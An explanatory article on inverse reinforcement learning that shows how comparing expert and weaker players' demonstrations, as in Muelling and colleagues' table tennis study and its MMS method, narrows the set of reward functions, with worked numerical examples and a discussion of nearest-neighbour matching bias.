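# Learning rewards by comparing expert and non-expert demonstrations

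## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why one expert is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour. The goal is represented by a reward function, which scores each thing the agent might do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL records usually come from an expert, and many methods assume that the expert acts optimally or nearly so. A smaller group of methods also uses records of people who do the task less well, and looks for a reward function under which the expert scores higher than they do.

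*Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Muelling, Boularias and colleagues, 2014) compared skilled and naive players in this way, focusing on their strategy rather than their strokes. A player who returns every ball safely to the same spot will usually lose, so a good player has to choose where and how to send the ball. IRL treats that choice as evidence of what the player values.

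### A rally as a Markov decision process

The usual model for such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each moment the player faces a state, which in table tennis includes the positions of the ball and both players. The player then takes an action, which is a return to some point on the opponent's side at some speed and in some direction. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier in the rally, which is what "Markov" means. To keep the model this simple, Muelling and colleagues left out spin and the habits of particular opponents, which a player can only guess at. One rally, recorded as a sequence of states and actions, is called a demonstration or trajectory.

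A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the player's action in each state. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it from a given state onward, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. Most papers discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t strokes ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten strokes away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

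Inferring a reward can be useful even in table tennis, where the rules already give plus one for winning a rally and minus one for losing it. Muelling and colleagues grant that this reward could be enough for a machine with an exact model of the game. Without such a model, learning from so rare a signal is slow. It is also unclear whether people play only for the point or acquire subgoals on the way to it. Other tasks have no rules that supply a reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive competently but could not write down how a good driver trades speed against following distance, lane choice and other factors.

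An alternative to inferring a reward is to copy the expert's actions directly. This works when the new situation resembles a recorded one, but a table tennis player meets new opponents, and the same stroke leads to different results against each of them. A reward can still apply against a new opponent when the recorded sequence of strokes no longer works.

### Linear rewards and feature totals

Most of the methods in this field assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measured properties, called features: how far from the opponent the ball lands, how fast it travels, and so on. If f(s, a) is the list of feature values and w the list of reward weights, then R = w·f. The features are fixed in advance and the weights are what IRL has to find. The value of a policy then takes a simple form:

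V = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ w·f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

V = w · E[ Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · F

Here E is the average over the rallies that the policy produces. The weights are the same at every stroke, so they move outside the sum, leaving F, the policy's feature totals (called "feature counts" or "feature expectations" in papers). In an invented rally of two strokes, without discounting, the first stroke lands 0.4 metres from the opponent at 5 metres per second, and the second lands 0.9 metres away at 7 metres per second. With weights of 10 on distance and 1 on speed, the rewards are 9 and 16, which add up to 25. The feature totals are 1.3 and 12, and 10 × 1.3 + 1 × 12 is also 25. A player's feature totals are therefore enough to compute the player's value under any weights, without going back to the rallies.

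Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem in the form that later work took over: given an MDP without its reward, and given observed, optimal behaviour in it, find the reward that this behaviour optimises. For a finite set of states, with rewards that depend on the state alone, they reduced the requirement to a list of linear inequalities, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out:

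(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action a

P₁ holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under the expert's actions, and Pₐ holds the corresponding probabilities under some other action. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the expert's policy. So the inequalities require that a player never gains by departing from the expert's choice once and then returning to the expert's policy.

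Abbeel and Ng set a weaker goal: a policy that does as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, whatever that reward might be. Matching the expert's feature totals, known as feature matching, is enough for this. If a learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and the weight vector w has length at most 1, then the two values w·F differ by at most ε. This holds for every permitted w, so the learner need not know which one is true, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the expert's reward. Feature matching is therefore good enough for imitation, but it does not help someone who wants to know why the expert plays well, or who wants a machine to play better than the expert.

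### What the expert's play leaves open

A reward of zero everywhere trivially satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities. Both sides are then zero whatever the expert did, and all behaviour, including the expert's, is equally optimal. A constant reward in an endless task has the same defect.

The scale of the rewards also can't be inferred from an optimal player's behaviour, however much of it we observe, because doubling all the rewards doubles the value of every policy and leaves their order unchanged.

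Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change the reward without changing the best policy. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′. In the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, what one step adds for arriving in a state, the next step subtracts for leaving it. If Φ is zero where the rally ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the player's actions. Every policy's value from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In table tennis, Φ might be 5 whenever the opponent is out of position and 0 otherwise. The shaped reward then adds a bonus for pulling the opponent wide and subtracts it when the opponent recovers or the rally ends. Someone reading this reward would conclude that the player values displacing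 the opponent, while someone reading the original might see a player who cares only about the point. Both rewards fit the same optimal play, which makes it hard to find out whether players have subgoals.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that positive rescaling and shaping are the only changes to a reward that preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. These changes are therefore harmless if a machine will optimise the inferred reward. Within one particular environment, though, many more rewards fit the expert's behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the full set. One can assign each state any number as its value, then set the rewards so that the expert's actions attain that number and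 all other actions fall short of it by any amount. This freedom remains because an optimal expert shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. Two such rewards can therefore have the same best strokes against the recorded opponent but different ones against the next opponent.

Expert demonstrations also contain little information about states the expert avoids. A strong player is seldom badly out of position, so the record has few examples of how to play from there. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward is almost unconstrained in states an optimal policy never visits. The main limit is that the reward must not make entering those states better than what the expert did instead.

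This ambiguity does not come from a shortage of data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, and a current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still calls the problem inherently ill-posed. Something from outside the expert's record has to narrow the choice. A fixed list of features helps by excluding any shaped reward that the features cannot express, but a poor list also excludes the true reward. Records of weaker players can narrow the choice further by removing candidates from the set of all rewards consistent with the evidence, which later papers call the feasible reward set.

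### Largest margin and maximum entropy

Ng and Russell's own tie-breaker was to prefer the reward that separates the expert's policy most sharply from other policies, with a bound on the size of the rewards and a penalty that favours small ones. Abbeel and Ng turned the same idea into a loop. The algorithm keeps a list of rival policies, and finds the weights w for which the expert's value exceeds that of every rival by the largest possible margin t:

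maximise t, subject to w·F(expert) ≥ w·F(rival) + t for every rival, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of rivals and repeats until the margin is smaller than some chosen ε. The length of w must be limited because otherwise scaling up w would increase any positive margin without bound. The all-zero reward has a margin of zero, so any reward with a positive margin beats it. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, performs the same calculation to find the widest possible gap between two groups of points. Here, one group is the expert's feature totals and the other is the rivals' totals. The algorithm generates the rivals itself, and each round needs a model of the environment good enough to compute an optimal policy.

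Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the margin principle can fail when the demonstrator is not very good, because there may be no single reward that makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They also note that feature matching is ambiguous, because many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same totals. They therefore chose, among all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature totals, the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the matching requires. In a task without chance events, that distribution gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(w·F), where F is now the feature totals of that single trajectory. A rally worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth three units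 more is about 20 times as likely, but no rally is certain. Fitting the weights means adjusting them until the model's average feature totals equal the demonstrator's.

With zero weights, the model now predicts that all trajectories are equally likely, which a skilled player's record contradicts. Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, a modest gain over 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest road.

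Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity from shaping remains under this model. But they also find that a demonstrator who makes worse errors less often reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. The frequency of each error indicates how bad it is, whereas a perfect player avoids the slightly worse stroke and the disastrous one equally. The result assumes unlimited data and an exactly known noise level, which no real set of recordings provides.

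### How mistakes enter the reward

The inferred reward is then reliable only if the mistakes are of the kind the model expects. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), a tutorial on a later version of the method for environments with chance events, explains that it treats suboptimal actions as random slips. Human errors, however, are often systematic. Suppose a player has only two returns, to the middle of the table and to the wide corner. The corner wins more points, but the player lacks the confidence to aim there and plays to the middle 70% of the time. If we assume the player is optimal, we must conclude that the middle is at least as good. The maximum-entropy model also gets this wrong, because it explains the 70:30 split as a preference for the middle, with a reward ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the corner's.

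This does no harm if the aim is only to predict the player, because the model will correctly forecast that seven balls in ten go to the middle. But a machine that optimises the inferred reward will send every ball to the middle, where the reward is higher, and so will make the player's frequent mistake every time. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the general hazard for rewards that people write by hand. An agent optimises the reward it has, even in situations that nobody had in mind when choosing it. An inferred reward carries the same risk, and its values have the least evidence behind them in states the demonstrator never visited.

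The Gradient recounts that Ng and Russell listed suboptimal demonstrators among the important problems they left open. More footage of the same player would not have solved this problem, because another ten thousand rallies would establish the 70% more precisely without changing the preference for the middle.

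## What a weaker player's record adds

More rallies by the same player could not correct the inferred reward, but rallies by a weaker player sometimes can. Suppose we know that the expert does better than this player. Under the true reward weights w, the expert's value must then be higher:

w·F(expert) > w·F(non-expert)

w·(F(expert) − F(non-expert)) > 0

We can compute both players' feature totals F from the recordings, so w is the only unknown. The inequality holds when the vector w makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the difference between the two players' totals, and fails otherwise. Only the direction of w matters, so one comparison rules out half of the directions in which w could point and leaves a half-space.

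### An example with two features

Take an invented game with two features: how far from the opponent the ball lands, and how high it bounces. The expert's totals for an average rally are (3, 1). Player A's are (1, 1), because A keeps the ball as low as the expert does but plays it closer to the opponent. Player B's are (3, 3), because B places the ball as well as the expert but lets it bounce high. Both are worse than the expert, so:

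expert − A = (2, 0), which requires 2w₁ > 0

expert − B = (0, −2), which requires −2w₂ > 0

A's record forces the weight on distance above zero, and B's forces the weight on height below zero. A quarter of the directions remain.

The inequalities so far don't determine the relative weight of the two features. Weights of (1, −0.01) and (0.01, −1) both satisfy them, although the first reward depends almost entirely on distance and the second almost entirely on height. Suppose a third player, C, has totals of (4, 2) and is also worse than the expert. The difference is (−1, −1), so −w₁ − w₂ must be above zero, and a unit of height must lower the reward by more than a unit of distance raises it. That leaves an eighth of the directions. A player with totals of (1, 3) would have added nothing, because the difference is (2, −2) and all the weights that survived A and B already satisfy that inequality.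 A weak player who is worse than the expert on every feature can thus be less informative than one who is better on one feature but still has a lower total reward.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) calculates how fast such comparisons could narrow the choice of reward if they were random. On average, log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) comparisons are enough to reduce the ambiguity by x%, so about seven would remove 99% of it. But real comparisons are not random. Six players from the same club will probably differ from the expert in the same few ways, so the later comparisons may remove very little ambiguity.

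The strict inequality also excludes a reward that is zero everywhere, which would require 0 > 0, and the expert's reward with its sign reversed, because if w·(difference) is positive, then −w·(difference) is negative. With true weights of (1, −1), the expert's value is 2 and A and B both have 0. Reversing the signs gives the expert −2 and leaves A and B at 0, which would make the expert the worst of the three.

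### Why the comparison can look redundant

If the expert is optimal, none of this seems to need a weaker player. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as that of every other policy, including A's and B's, so IRL already imposes the inequality w·(F(expert) − F(A)) ≥ 0 when it assumes an optimal expert. In a fully known environment, we could write this inequality down without observing A.

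The redundancy is visible in Brown and colleagues' proof that rankings help. They describe the weights that make a policy optimal as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each other policy. A complete ranking of all policies produces the same half-spaces, plus others that compare the non-optimal policies with each other. Only these extra half-spaces can shrink the set of weights further. An expert/non-expert label supplies none of them, because it puts all the weaker players into one group.

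*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019; written in 2011) gives a small example of what an optimal expert's choices may not reveal. An agent has three actions to choose from, and the expert takes the best one. A reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other two makes the expert optimal, even if one of those two is far worse than the other. This does no harm while the best action is available, but if the environment changes and that action stops working, an agent with the inferred reward has no reason to avoid the worst one. Labelling both alternatives "non-expert" would not help, since someone has to say which of them is worse. Methods that rank many attempts use this information.

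### What the weaker records supply

The redundancy argument assumes that we can evaluate every other policy. To find the feature totals of a policy that nobody has played, we need a simulator or a model of the environment, and in table tennis that model would have to include a human opponent. Muelling and colleagues considered this too difficult. They searched their recorded players for the one with the highest average value instead of computing a new rival policy in each round. In one method, they also estimated what the weaker players achieved from states similar to the expert's. Even if the inequality for player A was already true, nobody could have computed its terms without A's rallies.

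A few players don't represent all possible policies, so comparing the expert with them can leave rewards under which the expert is far from optimal. A complete model of the game would have excluded those rewards. In the example, the comparisons with A and B don't rule out the weights (1, −0.01). Under those weights, the best plan might be to hit the ball as wide as possible at any height, which none of the three players did.

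Random play can also provide a contrast. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest choosing, from all the rewards that fit the expert, the one that gives the largest gap in total reward between the expert and a suboptimal policy, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random. But a table tennis player who swings at random differs from an expert in almost every way, including whether the ball reaches the table, so the gap reveals little about strategy.

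Failures are more instructive when people are trying to succeed. In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and Zhang had volunteers use virtual reality controllers to steer a simulated robot's gripper towards cuboids and mugs, while a physics engine tested whether each grasp was stable. With the cuboids, 87 attempts succeeded and 33 failed. The failures mostly followed the same path as the successes until the last few steps, when the fingers touched the object slightly away from a stable position. When two records agree almost everywhere, subtracting one total from the other cancels the steps they share, so the difference comes from the few steps that differ.

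The weaker record also replaces "at least as good" with "better", which rules out the all-zero reward without a separate tie-breaking rule. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that any pair of unequally ranked demonstrations is enough to rule it out. An algorithm still has to fix the length of w separately.

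Comparisons are most useful when the expert is not optimal, which is probably the case for every human player. "Better than A" can then be true while "at least as good as any possible policy" is false. Suppose the true weights are (1, −1), and that a strategy nobody has recorded would reach totals of (4, 1). It is better than the expert's, with a value of 3 against 2. A method that assumes an optimal expert must nevertheless require:

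w·((3, 1) − (4, 1)) ≥ 0, which means −w₁ ≥ 0

It therefore concludes that landing the ball far from the opponent is worthless or harmful, which excludes the true reward. Adding the comparison with A, which requires w₁ > 0, leaves no possible weights. If we instead drop the assumption that the expert is optimal and keep the comparisons, the true weights remain among the candidates. A machine that optimised them would choose the (4, 1) strategy and outplay the expert. Brown and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they looked for a reward that explains the ranking of the demonstrations instead of one that justifies the demonstrations.

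Even when the expert is optimal, a weaker player's record can narrow the set of possible rewards if we know roughly how much worse that player is. The expert's choices don't show how bad other actions are, but a limit on the weaker player's shortfall also limits how bad that player's actions can be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows that this works only if the weaker player sometimes acts differently from the expert and the limit is reasonably tight.

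### A reward that no comparison removes

If the features are unrestricted, a single reward satisfies every comparison between the expert and a weaker player. It is 1 when a player does what the expert did in that state and 0 otherwise. An expert who always plays the same stroke in the same state receives the maximum every time, and anyone who departs from those strokes receives less. The strict inequality therefore holds for A, B and any other weaker player we might record later who plays at all differently from the expert.

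Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this reward in a more general argument. They ask what we can learn from people's behaviour if we know neither what they want nor how well they plan, and describe three simple explanations that fit any behaviour. The person might want nothing and act as they do regardless. They might want to do exactly what they did, and choose it at each step. Or they might want the opposite, and choose the worst action at each step. Knowing that the expert is better than someone else rules out the first explanation, because its reward is zero everywhere, and the third, because its reward ranks the expert last, but it doesn't rule out the second.

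Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to separate a person's goals from their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any complete explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. A reward function that rewards whatever the person did requires only this description and a short instruction to reward it. A realistic account of the person's goals and biases is likely to be longer.

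This reward is useless for most of what IRL is meant to do, because it is only the expert's record in another form. A machine that optimises it will copy the expert, mistakes included. Methods that use only expert data can end up with something close to it. For example, Kim and colleagues' method sets the reward to zero for any state-action pair missing from the expert's data.

Choosing the reward that gives the largest gap between the expert and a weaker player makes this worse. Suppose each combination of state and action can have any reward between 0 and 1, with no other restriction. The gap is then largest when the reward is 1 for everything the expert did more often than the weaker player, and 0 for everything else. All these habits of the expert get the same reward, whether or not they helped to win the point.

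Strict comparisons do exclude a similar reward, which Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues construct for a group of demonstrators in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026). It assigns the same positive amount to everything that any of them did, and zero to anything else. All the demonstrators are then optimal, so the reward fits however good we believe each of them to be. But it also gives them all the same value, so knowing that one of them is better than another is enough to rule it out.

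### What a short list of features prevents, and what it costs

A short, fixed list of features usually prevents the inferred reward from favoring strokes just because an expert played them. If distance and height are the only features, two strokes that land equally far from the opponent and bounce equally high must earn the same reward, whether an expert or a beginner played them. Because the reward depends only on distance and height, we can apply it to players and situations outside the recordings.

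Someone has to choose the list of features, and the true reward may not be on it. Muelling and colleagues picked their features by hand, choosing those that seemed most relevant to the task. They considered a method that builds features automatically, but it also requires someone to name the relevant components first, and it can produce redundant features that dominate the result. Their own features overlap somewhat, since where a ball lands depends partly on the angle at which the player sent it. When two features always rise and fall together, only their combined effect can be learned from the comparisons, and the algorithm's built-in bias determines how the weight is divided between them.

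A missing feature can make the result misleading. Suppose the expert in the example wins through spin, and the spinning balls also land wide. Spin is not on the list, so the comparison with A attributes the expert's success to distance. A machine trained on that reward would hit wide balls without spin and lose.

The features can also measure the right things in the wrong form. Suppose a fourth player, D, has totals of (5, 1) and loses because such wide shots often miss the table. The comparison with A requires w₁ > 0, but the comparison with D requires w₁ < 0. The expert's totals lie halfway between those of A and D, so no weighted sum can score the expert above both. Adding the square of the distance as a third feature would solve this, because the reward could then peak at a moderate distance.

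Each added feature, however, makes it easier to fit the comparisons by accident. With ten features and five weaker players, we have ten weights to choose and only five conditions to meet, so we can almost always find weights that rank the expert first. We could usually do the same for a weaker player we had mistaken for the expert. Neural networks, which learn their own features, are even more flexible. Brown and colleagues, who use them in their work on extrapolation, acknowledge that a learned reward could overfit the rankings, but think the large number of pairwise comparisons probably prevented this in their tests. Weights that separate the expert from the recorded players are therefore weak evidence on their own. A better test is whether the same weights rank the expert above weaker players whose rallies we didn't use to find them.

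## Comparing two players in the same state

The comparisons so far have used a player's feature totals for an average rally. These totals mix strokes from very different situations, so two players' totals can differ because the players choose different strokes or because they receive different balls. Muelling and colleagues also compared players state by state, with a method they call Maximum Margin of State values (MMS). For each expert stroke, MMS finds moments when weaker players were in a similar situation and compares what the expert and the weaker players did over the next few strokes.

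### Starting from every stroke

If we count reward from the serve to the end of the rally, we assume that the serve largely determines everything after it. Muelling and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because table tennis players are unlikely to plan more than a few strokes ahead. Counting only the first few strokes after the serve would match that limit but leave out the later strokes, which often decide the point.

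MMS starts a new short count at every stroke. Each count covers up to H strokes, where H is the planning horizon. If the expert plays five strokes in a rally and H = 3, the counts cover strokes 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 5, 4 to 5, and 5 alone.

For each of these counts, we need to know what the non-experts would have collected from the same state. Ball positions and speeds vary continuously, so probably no non-expert was ever in exactly that state. Muelling and colleagues estimate the answer from the k most similar states in the non-experts' rallies, a standard technique called k-nearest neighbours.

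### Finding similar states

A state describes the incoming ball by the place where it bounces, its speed and two bounce angles. It also includes the player's position, the opponent's position, velocity and elbow position, and the phase of the rally (the player's serve, the opponent's serve or neither). That makes thirteen numbers if the opponent's velocity counts as one. Muelling and colleagues measure the similarity of two states s and s′ with a Gaussian function:

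K(s, s′) = exp(−(s − s′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s′))

Σ is a diagonal matrix with one scale for each variable, so the exponent is minus the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its scale. The similarity is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as the states move apart. The Gaussian shape has no effect on the result, because MMS uses K only to pick the k most similar states and weights them equally. Kernel regression, which Muelling and colleagues mention as an alternative, would give closer states more weight.

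The scales in Σ matter much more, since they determine whether a ten-centimetre difference in the ball's position counts for more than a difference of one metre per second in its speed. Muelling and colleagues set them to the measured standard deviations of the data. Taken literally, this makes the result depend on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies a squared difference by 10,000 but the standard deviation by only 100, so positions would count a hundred times as much. Dividing by the variance would avoid this.

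*Modeling and Learning of Complex Motor Tasks* (Mülling, 2013), a doctoral thesis by the study's lead author, gives an earlier account of the same study. It does not resolve the question, because it calls the entries of Σ only "weight parameters". The thesis also lists a shorter state, without the opponent's elbow or velocity, but reports exactly the same reward differences between players, so the two texts probably describe the same calculation.

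### Averaging the next few strokes

Once the neighbours are known, MMS averages the features over the next H strokes, or over the strokes that remain if the rally ends sooner. It does this for the expert and for each neighbour. If m is the number of strokes in the window that starts at stroke t, the value is:

V(sₜ) = w · (1/m) Σ f(sᵢ, aᵢ), for i = t, …, t + m − 1

There is no discounting inside the window. The estimate for the non-experts is the average of the k neighbours' values.

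This example uses invented numbers and a single expert state, with H = 2 and k = 2. Its two features, each scaled from 0 to 1, are how far from the opponent the ball lands and how fast it travels.

| | Next stroke | Stroke after that | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Neighbour 1 | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| Neighbour 2 | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) |

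The two neighbours average (0.4, 0.55), so the expert's values are higher by (0.3, 0.15). From this position, the expert places the ball farther from the opponent than the others do and hits it somewhat faster.

Muelling and colleagues divide the summed features by the number of strokes in the window in their text, but not in their algorithm listing. When every window contains H strokes, leaving out the division only multiplies everything by H. Near the end of a rally, where windows can contain fewer strokes, it can reverse the result. Suppose H = 3, and the expert finishes the rally with one stroke that scores 0.9 on distance, while a neighbour plays three strokes that score 0.5 each. The expert is ahead by 0.4 on the averages, but behind by 0.6 on the sums (0.9 against 1.5), because the expert ended the point sooner.

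Muelling and colleagues probably intended an average, since their shorter workshop paper in *MLSA13* (Zimmermann and Davis, 2013) defines the value itself as an average over the horizon.

Averaging also gives the end of a rally more influence. In the five-stroke rally with H = 3, the expert's last stroke makes up 1/3 of one average, 1/2 of the next and all of the last, for a total weight of about 1.83. The opening stroke makes up 1/3 of only one average. This suits a method meant to preserve information about how points end.

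### Solving for the weights

Let Δ be the sum of the feature differences over all the expert's recorded strokes. MMS chooses the weights that maximise the summed difference in value, minus a penalty on large weights:

J(w) = Σ (V(expert) − V(non-experts)) − λ‖w‖² = w·Δ − λ‖w‖²

The positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the weights from growing without bound. To find the maximum, we set the gradient to zero:

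Δ − 2λw = 0

w = Δ / (2λ)

The penalty makes J curve downwards in every direction, so this is the only solution. The choice of neighbours does not depend on w, so one pass through the recordings is enough. Abbeel and Ng's loop, by contrast, must find a new rival policy in every round.

In the example, Δ is (0.3, 0.15). With λ = 0.5 the weights are (0.3, 0.15), and with λ = 0.05 they are (3, 1.5). Either way, distance counts twice as much as speed. λ therefore sets only the scale of the reward, so we can interpret a reward difference of 1.2 between two players only by comparing it with other differences under the same weights.

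MMS adds up all the differences, so a large advantage in one state can make up for a disadvantage in another. Despite its name, it does not maximise a margin in the way a support vector machine does, where the closest rival determines the size of the margin. Suppose the expert has a second recorded state, where the difference is (−0.1, 0.05). Δ becomes (0.2, 0.2), so the two features now have equal weight. With weights of (1, 1), the expert is 0.45 ahead of the neighbours in the original state but 0.05 behind them in the new one. MMS allows these weights, but a requirement that the expert be better in every state would rule them out.

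Summing over the matched states also limits how far the comparison can narrow the choice of reward. Hundreds of states become one vector, Δ, and requiring w·Δ to be positive excludes only half of the possible directions for w, as a single comparison between two players did. The penalty then selects the direction in the middle of the remaining half. A different penalty would select a different reward from the same recordings. If we limited the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares, the solution would put all the weight on the feature with the largest difference, which is distance in the one-state example, and none on speed.

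The maximum of J is ‖Δ‖²/(4λ), which is positive whenever Δ is nonzero, so MMS would also find weights that favour a beginner mislabelled as the expert. It is safest to read the weights as a table of average differences between the expert's strokes and those of other players in similar positions.

### Features that rise and fall together

MMS weights each feature in proportion to its own difference, without accounting for the other features. If two features rise and fall together, both are weighted in full for what may be a single effect. Suppose we add a feature to the example that duplicates distance. The differences are then 0.3, 0.15 and 0.3, so the combined weight of distance relative to speed rises from 2:1 to 4:1, even though the players' behavior is unchanged.

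Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for telling two groups apart, corrects for this. It multiplies Δ by the inverse of the covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies and how closely the features vary together:

w ∝ S⁻¹Δ

Suppose we measure distance and sideways angle in standard deviations, and their correlation is 0.8. The expert is ahead by 0.3 on distance and by 0.24 on angle. The lead on angle is exactly what the correlation predicts from the lead on distance, since 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. MMS weights the two features 5:4. The discriminant gives:

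S⁻¹Δ = (0.3 − 0.8 × 0.24, 0.24 − 0.8 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.8²) = (0.3, 0)

Angle gets no weight, because it adds nothing once we know the distance.

However, the discriminant requires a reliable estimate of S. Muelling and colleagues use twenty features, so S has 210 distinct variances and covariances to estimate. Nine of the features describe how close the ball landed to the centres of nine regions of the table, expressed as shares that always add up to one. S therefore has no inverse unless we drop one of the shares or adjust the matrix. When features are nearly redundant, small errors in S can produce large weights with opposite signs, whereas the MMS weights would barely change. The discriminant also favours whichever feature separates the players most cleanly, which may not be what the expert was aiming for.

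In MMS too, the differences in the nine shares must add up to zero, so their weights must as well. A region where the expert plays less often than the others gets a negative weight, even if the expert doesn't mind playing there.

### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians use nearest-neighbour matching to estimate the effect of a treatment when they have records but no experiment. They cannot observe a treated patient's outcome without the treatment, so they estimate it with the average outcome of untreated patients who have similar characteristics. In MMS, the treatment is being the expert, the patient's characteristics are the state, and the outcome is the features of the next H strokes. MMS finds matches only for the states that the expert reached, so it corresponds to estimating the average effect on the treated.

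The main weakness of this estimator is bias. A neighbour is never in quite the same state, and if the outcome depends on the state, part of the measured difference comes from the mismatch. Viel, Truquet and Yamane (2025), in *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching*, describe how fast this bias shrinks as the number of recorded cases n grows. If the expected outcome changes at a limited rate from one state to the next, the bias is at most a constant times

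(k/n)^(1/d)

where d is the number of variables in the match. With k = 1 and 10,000 recorded strokes, this factor is 0.01 for two variables and 0.46 for twelve. To halve it, we would need four times as many strokes with two variables and 4,096 times as many with twelve.

Muelling and colleagues had far fewer than 10,000 rallies. The scores they report for the non-experts' competitive games add up to 526 rallies. The cooperative games added more strokes, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

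If the outcome varies more smoothly, the bound improves to (k/n)^(2/d), because the errors from neighbours on opposite sides of a state partly cancel. Viel and colleagues show that this cancellation can fail near the edge of the region where data exist, because all the neighbours lie on one side. They prove that it still holds overall if the region has a sufficiently regular shape. Under their conditions, a single neighbour is enough for the estimate to converge at the usual statistical rate with up to four variables, but MMS has about twelve.

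Collecting more data can make the result more misleading. *Augmented match weighted estimators for average treatment effects* (2023) cites a result by economists Alberto Abadie and Guido Imbens that the ratio of bias to random error is of order N^(1/2 − 1/d) for a sample of size N and d variables. With one variable, this ratio falls as the sample grows. With twelve, a hundredfold increase in data can make it nearly seven times as large. The estimate then looks more precise even though most of its error remains.

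These are worst-case rates, and the table tennis data may be easier to match than thirteen variables suggest. For example, the opponent's elbow moves with the rest of the body, so it hardly adds a dimension. Muelling and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the estimate depends on how dense the data are, and report that most of their data were adequately concentrated in a small region. This is more reassuring for ordinary exchanges than for the unusual positions in which an expert may win points.

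Variables that hardly affect the choice of stroke can also lead to a poor match between states. Suppose we compare twelve variables, each measured in standard deviations. One non-expert state agrees with the expert's on eleven of them, but the ball bounces one standard deviation away. Another differs by 0.3 standard deviations on all twelve. The squared distances are 1 and 12 × 0.3² = 1.08, so MMS selects the first state, even though the ball is in the wrong place. Serves should also be compared only with other serves, but MMS treats the phase of the rally as just another variable in the distance.

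A larger k averages out chance events in individual rallies but includes less similar states. *Augmented match weighted estimators for average treatment effects* notes that the usual recommendation is k = 1, to keep the bias low, but *Estimation based on nearest neighbor matching* (2021) points out that any fixed number of matches leaves more random error than the best possible estimator would have. For MMS, a small k seems better, because Δ is a sum over all the expert's strokes and much of the random error in individual matches cancels out. Neither Muelling and colleagues nor Mülling reports which k they used, so anyone repeating the study would have to choose one and should check that a different choice does not change the weights much.

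### States that only the expert reaches

A search for nearest neighbours always returns k states, however far away they are. Suppose the expert often drives the opponent far out to one side, and no beginner does. The most similar states in the beginners' rallies will have the opponent near the middle of the table, where the beginners' shots land 0.4 from the opponent on average. The same shots would have landed 0.8 away from an opponent who was out wide, compared with 0.9 for the expert's shots. The true difference in shot selection is therefore 0.1, but MMS measures it as 0.5 and greatly overstates the weight on distance.

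Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. Viel and colleagues assume that it does not occur. They require the recorded cases to have at least a minimum density wherever a case that needs a match can appear. In table tennis, this would mean that beginners sometimes reach every kind of position the expert reaches.

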